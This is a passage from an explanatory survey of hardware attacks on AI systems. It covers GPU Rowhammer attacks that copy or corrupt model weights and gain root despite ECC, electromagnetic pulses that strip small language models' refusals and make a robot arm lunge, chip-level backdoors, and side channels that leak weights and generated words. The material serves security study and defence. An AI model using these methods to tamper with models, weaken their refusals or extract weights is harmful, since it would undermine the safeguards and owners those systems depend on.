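In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this control to copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory while a server was running the model. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the matrix multiplication for many AI programs. This cut the accuracy of five classifiers from between 57% and 80% to 0.1%, but changed their running time by less than 7%.

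The team first tried 1,000 random changes to the library's code, but none harmed all the models. A systematic search for the right instruction, run on the attacker's own copy, then narrowed 5,436 candidates to one in under two hours. The attacker has to know which versions of the software the victim uses.

This attack leaves the weights in memory exactly as the supplier released them, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The team calls it stealthy for this reason, but its effect is easy to notice because the classifier is right only once in a thousand times. A less destructive change to the code might be much harder to spot, but the team did not test one.

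Page-table control would also remove the two main obstacles to chosen-bit attacks on language models. An attacker who can read the GPU's memory doesn't need to know the weights in advance, and one who can write to it doesn't need a weak memory cell at the chosen bit. Attacks that other researchers have tested only in software, such as planting a false answer with a few bit flips, should then work on a real GPU. This is an inference, because GPUBreach reports reading a language model's weights but altering the results only of image classifiers.

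### From the GPU to the host computer

A program that controls the GPU's page tables may also be able to take over the computer. Each entry in the tables has a field that marks whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory, because GPUs routinely exchange data with main memory. An attacker who can change this field can make the GPU access any address in main memory, unless something blocks the access.

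The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) is hardware meant to block this. It sits between devices and main memory and restricts each device to the areas the operating system has assigned to it. When the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the areas of main memory that NVIDIA's driver shares with it.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only when the IOMMU is off. The attacker can then read and change all of main memory, including the operating system's record of a program's privileges. By editing this record, an ordinary program can give itself root access, or full control of the machine. NVIDIA and AMD recommend switching the IOMMU on, but Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) that it is off by default in BIOS settings, the computer's basic configuration.

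GPUBreach gains root access even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting bugs in the GPU driver. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through shared memory, and the driver doesn't check some of the numbers in those messages, such as a message's length. An attacker who controls the GPU can enter a false length, which makes the driver copy too much data and overwrite part of its own memory with values the attacker chose. Lin and colleagues found dozens of similar missing checks in the driver. The attacker must also learn certain kernel addresses first, which the team assumes is possible through a side channel.

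The Hacker News (2026) reported the three page-table attacks together, as threats to the whole host, but they rely on different weaknesses. GPUBreach combines a hardware fault with a software flaw. The software part worked on every driver version the team tested, and on a laptop version of the RTX 3080 and the L4, a server card. The team could not flip bits on those two cards and had to simulate the flips, so these tests show that the driver is vulnerable there, but not that Rowhammer works. NVIDIA could close this route to the host by adding the missing checks, but an attacker could still take over the GPU's own memory.

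None of this requires a second customer on the machine. Besides changing a model's weights in memory, someone with root access can replace the model file or the program that checks its signature.

### What ECC repairs and what it misses

All the attacks described so far work only with ECC off, as it is by default on these cards. ECC stores data in patterns that differ from each other in several bits, so a slightly damaged pattern still resembles the original. A toy version stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory should hold 0000, ECC handles errors like this:

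| Flipped bits | Pattern in memory | What ECC does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the nearest valid pattern | Correct |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally near | Detected but not repaired |
| Three | 0111 | Changes the first bit to get 1111, the nearest valid pattern | Wrong, and recorded as repaired |

Engineers call this kind of code SECDED, for "single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting". Real codes need far fewer extra bits. NVIDIA has not published the code it uses. In their GPUThor study, Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 adds one check byte to every 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. That is one bit short of the nine check bits a full SECDED code needs for that much data, so either the real arrangement differs from the inferred one or ECC misses some double flips as well.

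Earlier attacks produced only a few scattered bit flips. Two were unlikely to fall within the same 16 bytes, so ECC could repair each one. GPUThor, published in August 2026, produces so many flips that some fall within the same 16 bytes.

GPUThor accesses the important rows much more often than any single decoy, whereas earlier attacks accessed both about equally often. This had not worked well on GPUs before, partly because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. The Toronto team found a way to prevent the merging. It also found that Target Row Refresh acts much less often than earlier studies had assumed, which leaves more time to hammer between refreshes. As a result, GPUThor reaches up to 110,000 activations between refreshes, compared with about 16,000 in GPUHammer.

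With ECC off, the team hammered four memory banks on each of four cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, for a day per bank. It found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, scaled up from the half gigabyte tested on the A6000 and the quarter gigabyte tested on each of the others. The best attack on DDR4 main memory had produced 550,000 per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks much harder to attack. A page-table attack that took up to 22 hours with GPUHammer's method, including the search for a usable flip, took the team about a minute on every card.

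Across the four cards, 387 pairs of flips each fell within the same 16 bytes, where ECC could at best detect them, not correct them. In two places, three flips fell together, which ECC could treat as a single flip. The A5000, the most vulnerable card, had 306 of the pairs and both triples.

These counts only predict what would happen with ECC on. The team could test that directly only on its own A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes the attack as defeating ECC on NVIDIA's "GDDR6 workstation GPUs", a broader claim than the evidence supports.

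On that A6000, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. A user who did this on a shared GPU could repeatedly interrupt other users' models without changing their weights. If each reset takes 18 minutes, as in an earlier study of GPU servers, the team estimates that the card would be unavailable almost a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one bank over 18 hours, the card flagged itself as defective and qualified for replacement under NVIDIA's rules.

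ECC also failed silently once. Three bits flipped close together, and ECC treated them as a single flip. It changed a fourth bit, recorded a successful repair and let the program continue with the wrong data, as in the last row of the toy example.

### Root access with ECC on

The team used both kinds of error to gain root access on the A6000. The flips have to hit the address part of a page-table entry, and 26 of the 94 detected errors and the one silent error did. Finding usable places without crashing the card took about four days. The attack on the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

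Nothing crashes after the silent error, so the attacker has time to exploit the driver bugs from GPUBreach. This route works even with the IOMMU on. The evidence for it is limited because it depends on one triple bit flip on one card.

The GPU shuts down when an error is detected, but this does not always stop an attack. The shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and until then the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. That is too short for the GPUBreach method, but if the IOMMU is off, the program can write directly to the record of its own privileges in less than a millisecond, and it keeps root access after the GPU has crashed.

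| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined five image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Read and changed all of the host's main memory |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Root access on the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On or off | Copied a language model's weights, ruined five image classifiers, gained root access on the host |
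| GPUThor, silent error | 114,000 (ECC off) | On | On | Root access on the host |
| GPUThor, detected error | 114,000 (ECC off) | On | Off | GPU crashes; root access on the host |

Both attacks that worked with ECC on assumed a machine with a single customer. The attacker has to predict where the driver will put the page tables, which is easier when nobody else is using the card's memory. So when several customers share a card with ECC on, crashes are the threat with stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues did not test GPUThor on any AI model, and GDDRHammer's target was a secret value in main memory. The direct evidence of damage to models comes from GPUHammer and GPUBreach, with ECC off.

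### Which cards are vulnerable

Many cards showed no flips. Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 cards from Ada, the generation after Ampere. GPUThor also found none on several Ada cards, including the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory. Even two Ampere cards with GDDR6, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, showed no flips, although they use the same GPU chip designs as the vulnerable models. GPUThor's tests of these extra cards covered one gigabyte of memory on each. The memory chips or their built-in defences may differ from those on the vulnerable cards. The A6000 turned out to be far more vulnerable than its first eight flips suggested, so these cards could also be vulnerable to a pattern that nobody has tried.

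The gap matters most for data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on the A30, another HBM card. The GPUThor study still argues that triple flips would allow root access on the A100 and later server cards, because their ECC is no stronger. The attack would require causing triple flips in HBM on a working GPU, and none of these studies did that.

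The A100 and H100 may also be vulnerable. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2, an older version of the memory these GPUs use, after about 20,000 activations, not far above the A6000's threshold. The A100 and H100 have additional ECC inside the memory chips that repairs single flips before they can be observed, so a test that finds no flips doesn't prove that none occurred. Attackers have already got past this kind of ECC in DDR5 main memory. But the built-in ECC does make an attack harder, because an attacker needs several flips close together to change the data the GPU reads. The A100 can also confine the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other customers' models.

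GDDR7, the memory in newer cards such as the RTX 5090, also has ECC inside the chips. GPUThor tested no GDDR7 cards and left attacks on them to future work.

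## What can someone do who can touch the chip or alter its design?

Someone holding a coil over a chip can make it compute with wrong numbers without running any program on it. In November 2026, Horvath and colleagues reported doing this to two NVIDIA boards running small language models, which then answered many requests they normally refuse. Someone who alters a chip before delivery may never need to go near it again. So far, the evidence for attacks on AI through altered chips comes from circuit designs and simulations, not manufactured chips.

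### How a disturbance becomes a wrong number

A chip works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, small memory units called registers capture the results of the last step, so every signal has to get through the arithmetic circuits before the next tick. An attacker who shortens one clock cycle makes the registers capture an unfinished result. An attacker can also do this by briefly lowering the supply voltage, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage.

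An attacker can use an electromagnetic pulse to cause faults without electrical contact, by holding a small coil close to the chip and sending a short, strong current through it. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can flip stored bits, delay signals or disrupt the circuits that control the program. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, note that nobody fully understands the details of this process for any commercial chip. Attackers therefore have to find out by trial what a pulse does.

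A laser is more precise because a focused beam can switch transistors at one small spot, where its light frees electric charge in the silicon. But the attacker first has to open the chip's package and needs specialised laboratory instruments (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*).

Attackers can cause some voltage faults without physical access. Software can lower a processor's voltage to save power, but a voltage too low for the clock speed causes errors. In Plundervolt, an attack published in December 2019, researchers used an undocumented control on Intel processors to cause wrong multiplications inside SGX, a protected area that Intel designed to be safe even from the machine's operator. Intel responded with an update that lets computer makers disable the control. *Lightning* (Sun et al., 2021) reports corrupting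 image classifiers through the voltage and frequency settings of ordinary GPUs.

Changing these settings normally takes administrator rights, which a co-tenant doesn't have. Someone with those rights can usually change a model in memory directly, so voltage faults from software matter mainly where the hardware is supposed to keep even administrators out.

### From toy networks to AI accelerators

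Fault attacks began in cryptography. According to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), they made it easy to extract secret keys even when attacking a cipher's mathematics was impractical. In 2018, Breier and colleagues were among the first to try them on neural networks. They aimed a laser at an 8-bit processor, the type used in the Arduino Uno hobbyist board, while it ran a very small network. The laser made the processor skip individual instructions, which could switch a neuron off regardless of its input. Hommes and colleagues write that changing the network's answer took 5 to 15 faults and that the attack worked less well on networks with more neurons.

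Later attacks needed fewer faults. In 2022, Fukuda and colleagues disturbed the clock of another small processor during the network's last step, which turns its scores into probabilities. The processor left a loop too early, and the network put every input in its first category.

*The Weight of a Bit* points out that an attacker who only wants to stop a device can cut its power. Faults that leave the device running are more worrying, and how long they last depends on what they hit. A pulse that changes a number on its way through the circuits causes a transient fault, so one answer may be wrong and the next one right. If the pulse changes something that the chip stores and reads again, such as a weight, the error can affect every later answer until somebody reloads the model.

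Kučerák and colleagues measured both kinds on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device that runs image classifiers. For each of three classifiers, they fired 256 single pulses at the stick and had it classify 512 images each time.

| Effect of one pulse while the stick was working | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear change in accuracy | 146 | 122 | 64 |
| Smaller change in accuracy | 1 | 7 | 41 |
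| Collapse that lasted until a reload | 61 | 79 | 48 |
| Device stopped working until restarted | 48 | 48 | 103 |

A collapse meant that accuracy fell from more than 70% to below 5%. The stick reported no error and kept returning answers. Reloading the model restored its accuracy every time, so the pulses had not damaged the chip.

Pulses also worked while the stick was idle with a model loaded, and 18% to 29% of them caused a lasting collapse, which a check during loading could not have caught. These rates come from one stick and from a spot that Kučerák and colleagues chose because pulses there caused many errors and relatively few crashes. The researchers could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted the weights, the program or the chip's settings.

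### Why encrypted memory turns one error into 16 random bytes

In FATCAT, Horvath and colleagues attack a harder target: a device that runs only authenticated software and is otherwise locked down. The attacker can send it ordinary prompts, repeat them and restart the device, but cannot log in. The team used two NVIDIA developer kits as stand-ins for such a device, the Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory and the Jetson AGX Thor with 128 GB. They ran two models with about one billion weights each, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

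Both boards encrypt their main memory by default, so someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory sees only scrambled data. The cipher works on 16-byte blocks, and every decrypted bit depends on all the encrypted bits in its block, so if a pulse changes even one encrypted bit, the whole block decrypts to effectively random data.

The processor uses these bytes without reporting an error, because every possible block decrypts to some value. The boards encrypt their memory but have no integrity check to detect the change, such as a short code stored with the data that no longer matches if the data changes.

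Sixteen bytes hold eight weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range. If all the bits are random, there is about a 98% chance that at least one weight exceeds a billion in magnitude. Encryption therefore prevents the attacker from controlling single bits but makes the typical error far larger. Without encryption, the errors would be smaller and would depend on the pulse and the data. Horvath and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would then be easier or harder.

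### One pulse while the model loads

A fault during loading can last as long as the model stays in memory. On the Thor board, the serving program converted each matrix of 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loaded, using one quantisation scale for the whole matrix, set to fit the largest weight. If a pulse turns one weight into 10^30, the scale becomes enormous and all the normal weights round to zero. In one Gemma trial, the scale rose from less than a thousandth to almost 10^29, and the model then behaved as if the matrix were missing.

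Deleting the right matrix can weaken a model's refusals while leaving most of its other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues had earlier traced refusal in chat models to a single pattern in their activations. To choose a target, an attacker can delete matrices one at a time in a copy of an open model and see which deletion reduces refusals most with the least damage to other abilities.

Horvath and colleagues showed that the effects of real pulses closely match these predictions. In 11 of 12 Gemma trials, at least 98 of the model's 100 answers were identical to those of a copy with the matrix deleted in software.

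They tested the models with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set, and had two other language models judge the answers. One fault in Llama cut its refusals from 98 to between 23 and 35 by the first judge's count, and from 95 to between 34 and 45 by the second's. These counts are ranges because the same fault led to slightly different answers after different restarts. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 47% to 46%. In Gemma, the best fault cut refusals from 93 to 47 by the first judge's count and did not lower the MMLU score.

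Many of the answers that replaced refusals were vague, off-topic or garbled. The first judge rated 32 to 38 of the damaged Llama's answers as unsafe, meaning they gave specific, usable harmful content, compared with 2 before the fault. The judges disagreed on up to 30% of the answers in some tests, so the exact counts are uncertain, but both found a large drop in refusals. The MMLU result is weaker evidence that the model still works well, because a score of 47% is not far above guessing and leaves little room for a drop.

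The outcome also depends on the model's design. When the team corrupted 16-bit weights without any conversion, every fault that changed Llama's data ruined the model. In Gemma, 70% of such faults only removed the matrix's contribution. Gemma normalises the output of each block, which reduces an overflowing result to zero, while Llama passes the result on to all later layers.

In most of the compact formats, errors in the quantisation scales did far more harm than errors in the 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The simulations introduced one random 16-byte error while Gemma read a prompt. Depending on the format, 23% to 63% of the scale errors in the parts tested added at least ten unsafe answers. The only exception was a type of scale that cannot hold very large values.

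### Pulses during an answer

A transient fault leaves the stored weights intact, and an attacker can try again if an attempt fails. Horvath and colleagues sent each of the 100 harmful requests 15 or 50 times, with a pulse each time. They counted the requests that got at least one unsafe answer, again using the first judge's ratings.

| Board and model | Unsafe at least once in 15 attempts | Unsafe at least once in 50 attempts |
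|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, Llama | 40% | 97% |
| Orin Nano, Gemma | 39% | 53% |
| Thor, Llama | 15% | 34% |
| Thor, Gemma | 28% | 40% |

One unsafe answer in 50 attempts is enough to count as a success, so these figures are not success rates per pulse. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying. The team set the models always to choose the most probable token, so random variation in wording does not explain the results. The figures for Thor are lower partly because the pulses were less precise, which the team thinks may be due to overheating.

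Simulations suggest how the attack works in Llama. The pulse corrupts a weight while the model reads the prompt, and the resulting value is so large that the next normalisation returns zeros. The layers above then store empty keys and values for the prompt. The weights are correct again when the model writes its answer, but those layers have no record of the request. The answer starts with a stray exclamation mark and often lacks the usual refusal.

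### A robot arm that lunges

The team also used the Orin Nano to run SmolVLA, a model with 450 million weights that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It controlled a small arm with six joints, whose task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a box. The model plans 50 steps at a time and regularly replaces the plan.

Horvath and colleagues sent one pulse during each of 163 loads of this model. Two of the loads crashed, and 17% left corrupted weights in memory. The team compared each corrupted model's plans with normal plans for the same eight situations. A third of the corrupted models, or about nine of the 163 loads, produced plans that moved a joint more than 100 degrees from its normal position. Most of the others produced invalid numbers, and a few changed the plan by less than 6 degrees. The file on disk still passes its signature check, which could complicate liability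 if the arm injured an operator.

Pulses during normal operation spoiled only one plan at a time. In the worst cases, the arm swung through most of its range in under a second, and the next plans brought it back within about two seconds. One video shows it rising and lunging towards a hand reaching into the box. The team reports that the arm twice made a pinching movement at one of the authors.

Simple safeguards would have stopped many of these movements. The robot's standard software halts when a plan contains invalid numbers, but for most of the experiments the team changed it to continue with the previous plan. That check would have missed the erratic plans from corrupted loads, which contained no invalid numbers. But in the episodes with the moving arm, all of these plans jumped by more than 10 degrees between steps, and 83% went beyond the joints' limits. A controller that rejected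 such commands could have blocked them whatever the cause. It would not catch the subtler faults, in which a pulse changed the plan by 10 degrees or more but the movement still looked ordinary. About 4% of the pulses sent while the model was processing its images and instruction caused faults of this kind.

### How far FATCAT's results carry over

The language-model tests used laboratory equipment. Horvath and colleagues also tried a set-up that costs less than $1,000. They report that it caused faults on the Orin Nano, but do not report that it got a model to answer harmful requests. The robot tests used a commercial pulse generator, the same make as the one in the Intel study, which Kučerák and colleagues describe as low-cost.

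The developer kits made the experiments easier because the team could log in to run and measure them and, for the loading tests, reload the weights with a command instead of a restart. An attacker on a locked-down device would have to restart it after each failed attempt, which can take minutes with a larger model. Horvath and colleagues also describe a narrow margin between removing a model's refusals and making it crash or write nonsense. They give no crash rate for the language models, so it isn't clear how many attempts the attack would normally take.

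All three models are small, and their weights are public. Someone attacking a proprietary model would have to find a target by trial and error on the device, which the team did not attempt. The team also did not test a model with a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. They argue that such a filter would run on the same hardware and could be faulted too, but the attacker would then have to defeat both the model and the filter.

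### A chip with a hidden circuit

A hardware trojan is a hidden function in an altered chip. Particular inputs can trigger it, so the attacker doesn't need to be near the chip at the time. In *HAMLOCK*, the manufacturer of a custom chip splits such an attack between the chip and the customer's model.

The manufacturer first changes the weights of one to three of the model's neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to a small pattern, such as a three-by-three-pixel square. After this change, the model still classifies images with the square correctly. On the altered chip, a tiny circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' activations. When these bits indicate that the square is present, another circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen category above all the others.

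Without the altered chip, the model put at most 0.6% of the marked images in the attacker's category. With the hidden circuits active, the one-neuron version succeeded every time on four sets of images, including traffic signs, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least 93% of the time. The changes lowered accuracy on normal images by less than three percentage points.

Common scanners missed the attack because they look for misbehaviour in the model, and this model has none. Two methods that reliably detected an ordinary backdoor did no better than chance on *HAMLOCK*'s model. Retraining did not remove the attack either, because the model already classified the marked images correctly.

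The claim that nobody could detect the complete system is less well supported. The two detection methods that worked were tried only on the model without the altered chip. The complete system was tested only with two other methods, which had also largely missed the ordinary backdoor.

The researchers designed the circuits and used standard chip-design software to estimate their size and power use, but did not build the chip. The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. Their extra power use was usually negligible but reached 3.4% in one very compact design. The researchers argue that normal differences between chips would hide such small additions, but they did not try any hardware inspection methods. Their claims cover only custom chips for small devices, not general-purpose processors or GPUs.

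Hommes and colleagues combine a tampered model with a hardware fault, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the chip's design. They train an image classifier to choose the attacker's category whenever one byte in an intermediate layer is 127. The model works correctly in normal use, but an attacker near the device can use a pulse or a voltage drop to set that byte. In two simple image-recognition tests on a small processor, the model chose the attacker's category in 95% to 100% of cases where the fault set the byte to 127.

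Defences that search for suspicious inputs can't detect this attack because the image contains no sign of it. But the attacker must tamper with the model before delivery and get close to the device afterwards. A signature check would stop someone from changing the model on its way to the device, but not from poisoning its training data.

### A chip that wears out on purpose

An attacker can also sabotage a chip without adding any circuits. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) proposes swapping some of the wires inside the chip's multipliers. A multiplier consists largely of small adders with three inputs each. Swapping two inputs doesn't change the sum, since 1 + 1 + 0 equals 1 + 0 + 1, so the chip gives correct results when it leaves the factory.

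The swap changes which transistors wear out. One common type of transistor switches on when its input is 0, and it gradually slows the longer it stays on. In the example, a transistor that used to receive a 1 now receives a 0. If the attacker chooses the swaps well, the transistors along the multiplier's slowest path wear out. Eventually, signals on that path arrive after the clock tick, and the register captures a wrong result, as it does when an attacker shortens a clock cycle.

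Manufacturers leave a safety margin for normal ageing, which Heidary and Joardar assumed would cover four years. They simulated 8-bit multipliers with all their adders rewired. After four years, 16% of all possible multiplications took too long. An image classifier called Darknet lost 55 percentage points of accuracy. BERT, an early and fairly small language model, lost 15 points on the simple task of classifying text as positive or negative. Accuracy stayed almost constant until the extra wear had used up the margin, so a test before delivery would find nothing wrong.

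These results come entirely from simulations, and Heidary and Joardar did not test a modern large language model. They also assumed that the clock speed stays the same for four years, but a host could slow the clock, which would give the signals more time and could delay the errors. The attacker cannot choose which answers go wrong, so the method is better suited to ruining a product or its maker's reputation than to producing a particular wrong answer.

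## What does a chip give away while it runs a model?

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes, so an attacker with a probe and enough recordings can work out some of those numbers. Researchers have recovered the layer settings of image classifiers, the weights of small networks, and single words from a small language model's answers. Nobody has copied a full large language model this way. An attacker can also use one program to gather information about another on the same hardware without a probe, by timing how busy the shared parts are.

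### Why emissions depend on the data

A circuit draws a short burst of current when a bit changes between 0 and 1. Changing a register from 00000000 to 11111111 switches eight bits, so it takes more current than changing it to 00000001, which switches one. The current also creates a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A pulse attack does the reverse, using a magnetic field to create current in the chip.

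Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, use two simple models of this leakage. When a new value overwrites an old one in a register, the signal grows with the number of bits that change. When a value travels over a connection inside the chip, the signal grows with the number of 1-bits it contains:

signal = base level + a × (number of 1-bits) + noise

Here, *a* is the extra signal from each 1-bit, and the noise includes everything else the chip is doing.

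Suppose an attacker knows a model's inputs and wants to find a weight. They record the signal during many runs, and each recording is called a trace. They then guess the weight, multiply it by each input and count the 1-bits in each result. If the guess is right, the counts should predict which runs gave a strong signal.

| Known input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1-bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1-bits |
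|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (00011) | 2 | 5 (00101) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (01001) | 2 | 15 (01111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (01111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |

If the signal is strongest for input 5, a weight of 3 fits better than a weight of 5. A weight of 6 fits equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. Real attacks mostly avoid such ties by targeting the running totals as the chip adds up the products.

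The attacker measures the match with the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Noise lowers the correlation to about 0.1 if it varies ten times as much as the useful signal, and to about 0.01 if it varies a hundred times as much.

Wrong guesses also show some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√N with N traces. To stand out among thousands of wrong guesses, the right one needs a correlation roughly five times as large. The attacker therefore needs about 25 divided by the square of the correlation:

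| Correlation of the right guess | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 25 million |

A signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many traces. This is why attacks on GPUs, where many calculations run at once and add noise, can take millions of traces.

### The model's architecture

A model's architecture is the number of layers it has and the type, size and other settings of each. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) showed that side channels could reveal the number of layers and neurons in a small network, as well as its weights. The version published in 2019, known as CSI-NN, used emissions and timing from two microcontrollers, the simple processors in many everyday devices. One was 8-bit and the other 32-bit, and the weight extraction failed on the 32-bit chip, according to a review of earlier attacks in *TPUXtract* (Kurian,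 Dubey and colleagues, 2025).

Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial AI chip whose internal design is secret. They removed the fan and heatsink from a development board and placed a probe over the chip to record its emissions. A layer of a model can have 5,530 possible combinations of settings. For each layer, they ran the candidate combinations on the chip and compared the emissions with those recorded from the victim model. Once they had identified a layer, they moved on to the next.

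The attack needed only one trace per candidate, but each layer took about three hours. At that rate, ResNet-50, which has 75 layers on this chip, would take more than nine days. Across 18 models, the attack recovered 99.91% of the layer settings correctly. In one model, the only error was a layer with 963 neurons instead of 965.

That figure doesn't cover the weights, or all the connections between layers. Some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and the researchers assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to load their own models onto the same set-up, which a locked-down product might prevent.

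An open language model's architecture is already public, so an attacker who recovers it mainly learns which model is running. Recovering the architecture of a secret model is a step towards recovering its weights, because attacks on weights are usually designed for an attacker who already knows the architecture.

### The weights

A model's weights stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can combine millions of traces. BarraCUDA did this on two Jetson boards, with the heatsinks removed and a probe held near the chip's power-supply components. Collecting the traces took ten days on the older board.

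*Kraken*, a follow-up by Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA's GPUs that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI models. These cores use the same weight with many inputs at once. The team predicted the combined signal of all these calculations instead of treating all but one as noise, which greatly reduced the number of traces needed.

| Attack and device | Position of the probe | Traces | What the researchers recovered |
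|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | On the board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and other parameters from two layers of an image classifier |
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | On the board | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano | Over the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both figures) | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network |
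| Kraken, RTX 4090 | One metre away, behind glass | 2 million | One weight of a language model, and a shortlist for two others |

The last experiment is the closest anyone has come to extracting a language model's weights from a large GPU. An antenna recorded emissions from the RTX 4090, a gaming card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. The team targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

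Without the seven known weights, the attacker might have to test up to 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight. The attacker would also need some control over the calculation, which is difficult because a language model converts each token into a fixed set of numbers. *Kraken* describes the long-distance attack as not yet practical.

Attackers can copy a larger model if they don't need every weight to be exact. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used a side channel on a microcontroller to split a network into simpler parts, which they solved mathematically. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of inputs. Their copy of a shortened MobileNet, a compact image classifier, matched the original on 88.4%.

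Such a copy can be useful even if imperfect. Coqueret and colleagues used their copies to create inputs altered to cause wrong answers, and about 96% of these also worked on the original models.

### Why nobody has copied a large language model this way

No published experiment has extracted a complete large language model by measuring a chip's power use or emissions, let alone a leading company's model from a data-centre GPU. BarraCUDA took about six minutes of computation to find one 16-bit weight from traces it had already collected. At that rate, one GPU would need about 800,000 years to find the weights of a 70-billion-weight model. An attacker could divide the work among many GPUs and improve the method, but even BarraCUDA's image classifier, with its millions of weights, was too large to extract in full.

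Data-centre GPUs also have many more processing units than a Jetson board. Horvath and colleagues suggest placing several probes over a large GPU to cover them all, but did not try it. Someone who could place probes inside a server might find it easier to record the weights as they pass between chips, if the connection isn't encrypted.

An attacker may not need to extract all the weights. Many companies adapt an open model with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the public ones unchanged. The attacker would then have to extract only the additional weights. *Kraken* proposes these as a more realistic target but does not demonstrate extracting LoRA weights.

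### Prompts, images and answers

A user's input may pass through the chip only once, so the attacker can't average measurements over millions of runs. Instead, they can train a recognition program in advance on a device they control. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used this approach to reconstruct images from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU.

The first such attack on a language model's words came in October 2026. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe under its processor. They targeted the last step before each token, in which the model multiplies 2,048 numbers by a large matrix to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The 2,048 numbers depend on what the model is about to write. The step takes about 22 milliseconds, which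 is long enough to record in detail.

The team collected 120,750 traces of the model writing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". A program trained on most of these traces identified the word from a single new trace 97.2% of the time. When trained on only 250 traces per word, it was right 89% of the time.

Words outside the training set were much harder to recover. A second program estimated the 2,048 numbers and used the model's public weights to rank the whole vocabulary. It never ranked an unfamiliar word first, but it put the right word in the top 100 in 67% of cases. It often picked related words, such as "doctor" for "clinic". So the attack could reveal that someone is discussing their health without revealing exactly what they said.

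Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from the estimated numbers and got the key word right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every prompt was just an instruction to say "hello" and the key word, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack could recover a prompt that the answer doesn't repeat.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and an electrical signal marked the start of the targeted step. The training and test traces came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a different device. The team did not test a GPU, which does more calculations at once.

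Several defences could make all these measurements harder. Metal shielding would stop an attacker from picking up emissions at a distance, but not one who can open the case. A chip could perform its multiplications in random order, or mix its numbers with random ones during the calculation. Horvath and colleagues warn that mixing in random numbers would slow the model down, but none of these studies measured by how much.

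### Spying from a program on the same hardware

An attacker who shares the chip with other users normally can't hold a probe over it, but can time their own programs. In one method, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with their own data, waits, and then reads the data back. If a read is slow, another program has probably pushed that data out of the cache.

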